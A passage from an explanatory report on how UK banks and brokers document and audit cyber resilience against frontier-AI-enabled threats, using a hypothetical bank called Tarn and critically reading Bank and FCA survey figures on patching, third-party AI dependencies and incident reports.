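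Following one example from start to finish often reveals more than reading a large set of reports. An auditor could choose one flaw in Tarn's login page and ask who first heard about it, who ranked it, when engineers installed the patch, how they knew it had worked, and what the board was told. If the engineers say the fix took nine days and the report to the board gives two, the bank has a problem that neither account would have revealed alone.

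A reasoned refusal is good evidence that a firm has acted on a request that begins with "should consider". For example, Tarn's record of why it won't let a tool disconnect the payments gateway by itself gives the expected number of false alarms, the hours of outage each option would cause, and a date for reviewing the decision. A supervisor who disagrees with the calculation can still see that the bank considered the request.

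Recording weaknesses honestly creates a risk for the firm. If Tarn writes down that its old payments system is dangerous and then does nothing, the document shows that it knew. But the rules require a self-assessment that includes weaknesses, and a bank with no record can't show that it made a reasonable choice with a limited budget. A bank can better protect itself by writing beside each weakness what it will do about it and when.

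The broker needs much less. Two pages could be enough: the name of the director who deals with the IT company, proof that every account uses multi-factor authentication, the date somebody last restored the customer records, how long that took, and a list of anything the firm has decided not to do yet.

### How firms have responded

There is little public evidence of how much firms have changed, though they say they are taking the threat seriously. The main figures come from the Bank and FCA survey reported by Financial News. Looking two years ahead, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to affect their risk to a moderate or high degree. 64% said vulnerability management and patching was the area where awareness of frontier AI had most increased management attention.

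Financial News does not report how many firms responded, how the authorities chose them or the full wording of the questions, so the percentages may not hold for all UK financial firms. Firms that have thought about frontier AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

The first result combines "moderate" and "high" answers, which are quite different. The total would be the same if 80% had said "moderate" and 8% "high" or the reverse, but the reverse would be much more alarming. The result is also a forecast, and a firm could expect a high impact either because it knows its systems are weak or because it has studied the threat carefully and prepared for it.

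The second result is about which area gained the most attention, so it doesn't mean that 64% of firms patch faster. The other 36% may also have increased their attention to patching, but by less than their attention to another area. The survey also can't show what the May statement achieved. Managers may have become worried because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five weeks before the statement, or because their own suppliers began sending more patches.

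Other results from the authorities' research on AI in finance point to a possible weakness in the third-party area. According to Wraight, 77% of respondents said they knew their in-house AI systems in depth, but only 24% said the same of systems from third parties. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. An auditor should treat this evidence cautiously, because a supplier has an interest in describing its own product as safe. These answers cover only AI systems, and firms may know more about their other software.

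Firms at least seem aware of the problem. In the survey, 40% rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected them to be one in one to three years. The overall figures may hide large differences between firms, though. Almost half of respondents reported ten or fewer AI systems, while ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems in the survey.

Hodge (2026), in *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*, reported in October that the FCA had warned that existing controls could not keep up with the risks that AI creates or exploits. This fits what firms told the FCA about the pressure on their engineers. Firms may have acted on the statement by searching for more flaws and so, at least for a time, ended up with more known flaws than before.

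Incident numbers don't show whether firms have become safer either. Firms reported 52% more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in May 2025, the previous peak of the last 18 months. But firms that had become better at detecting attacks would report more of them even if they were also becoming safer. It would be useful to know how long firms took to contain each attack and whether they stayed within their tolerances, but the authorities have not published that.

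Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, and is preparing a separate exercise on how the authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous cyber incidents. The stress test will let the Bank compare how firms respond to the same scenario, which it can't do with self-assessments because each firm chose its own scenario. A bank like Tarn may not take part, but it could use the published scenario for its own rehearsal and compare its recovery time with its tolerance.
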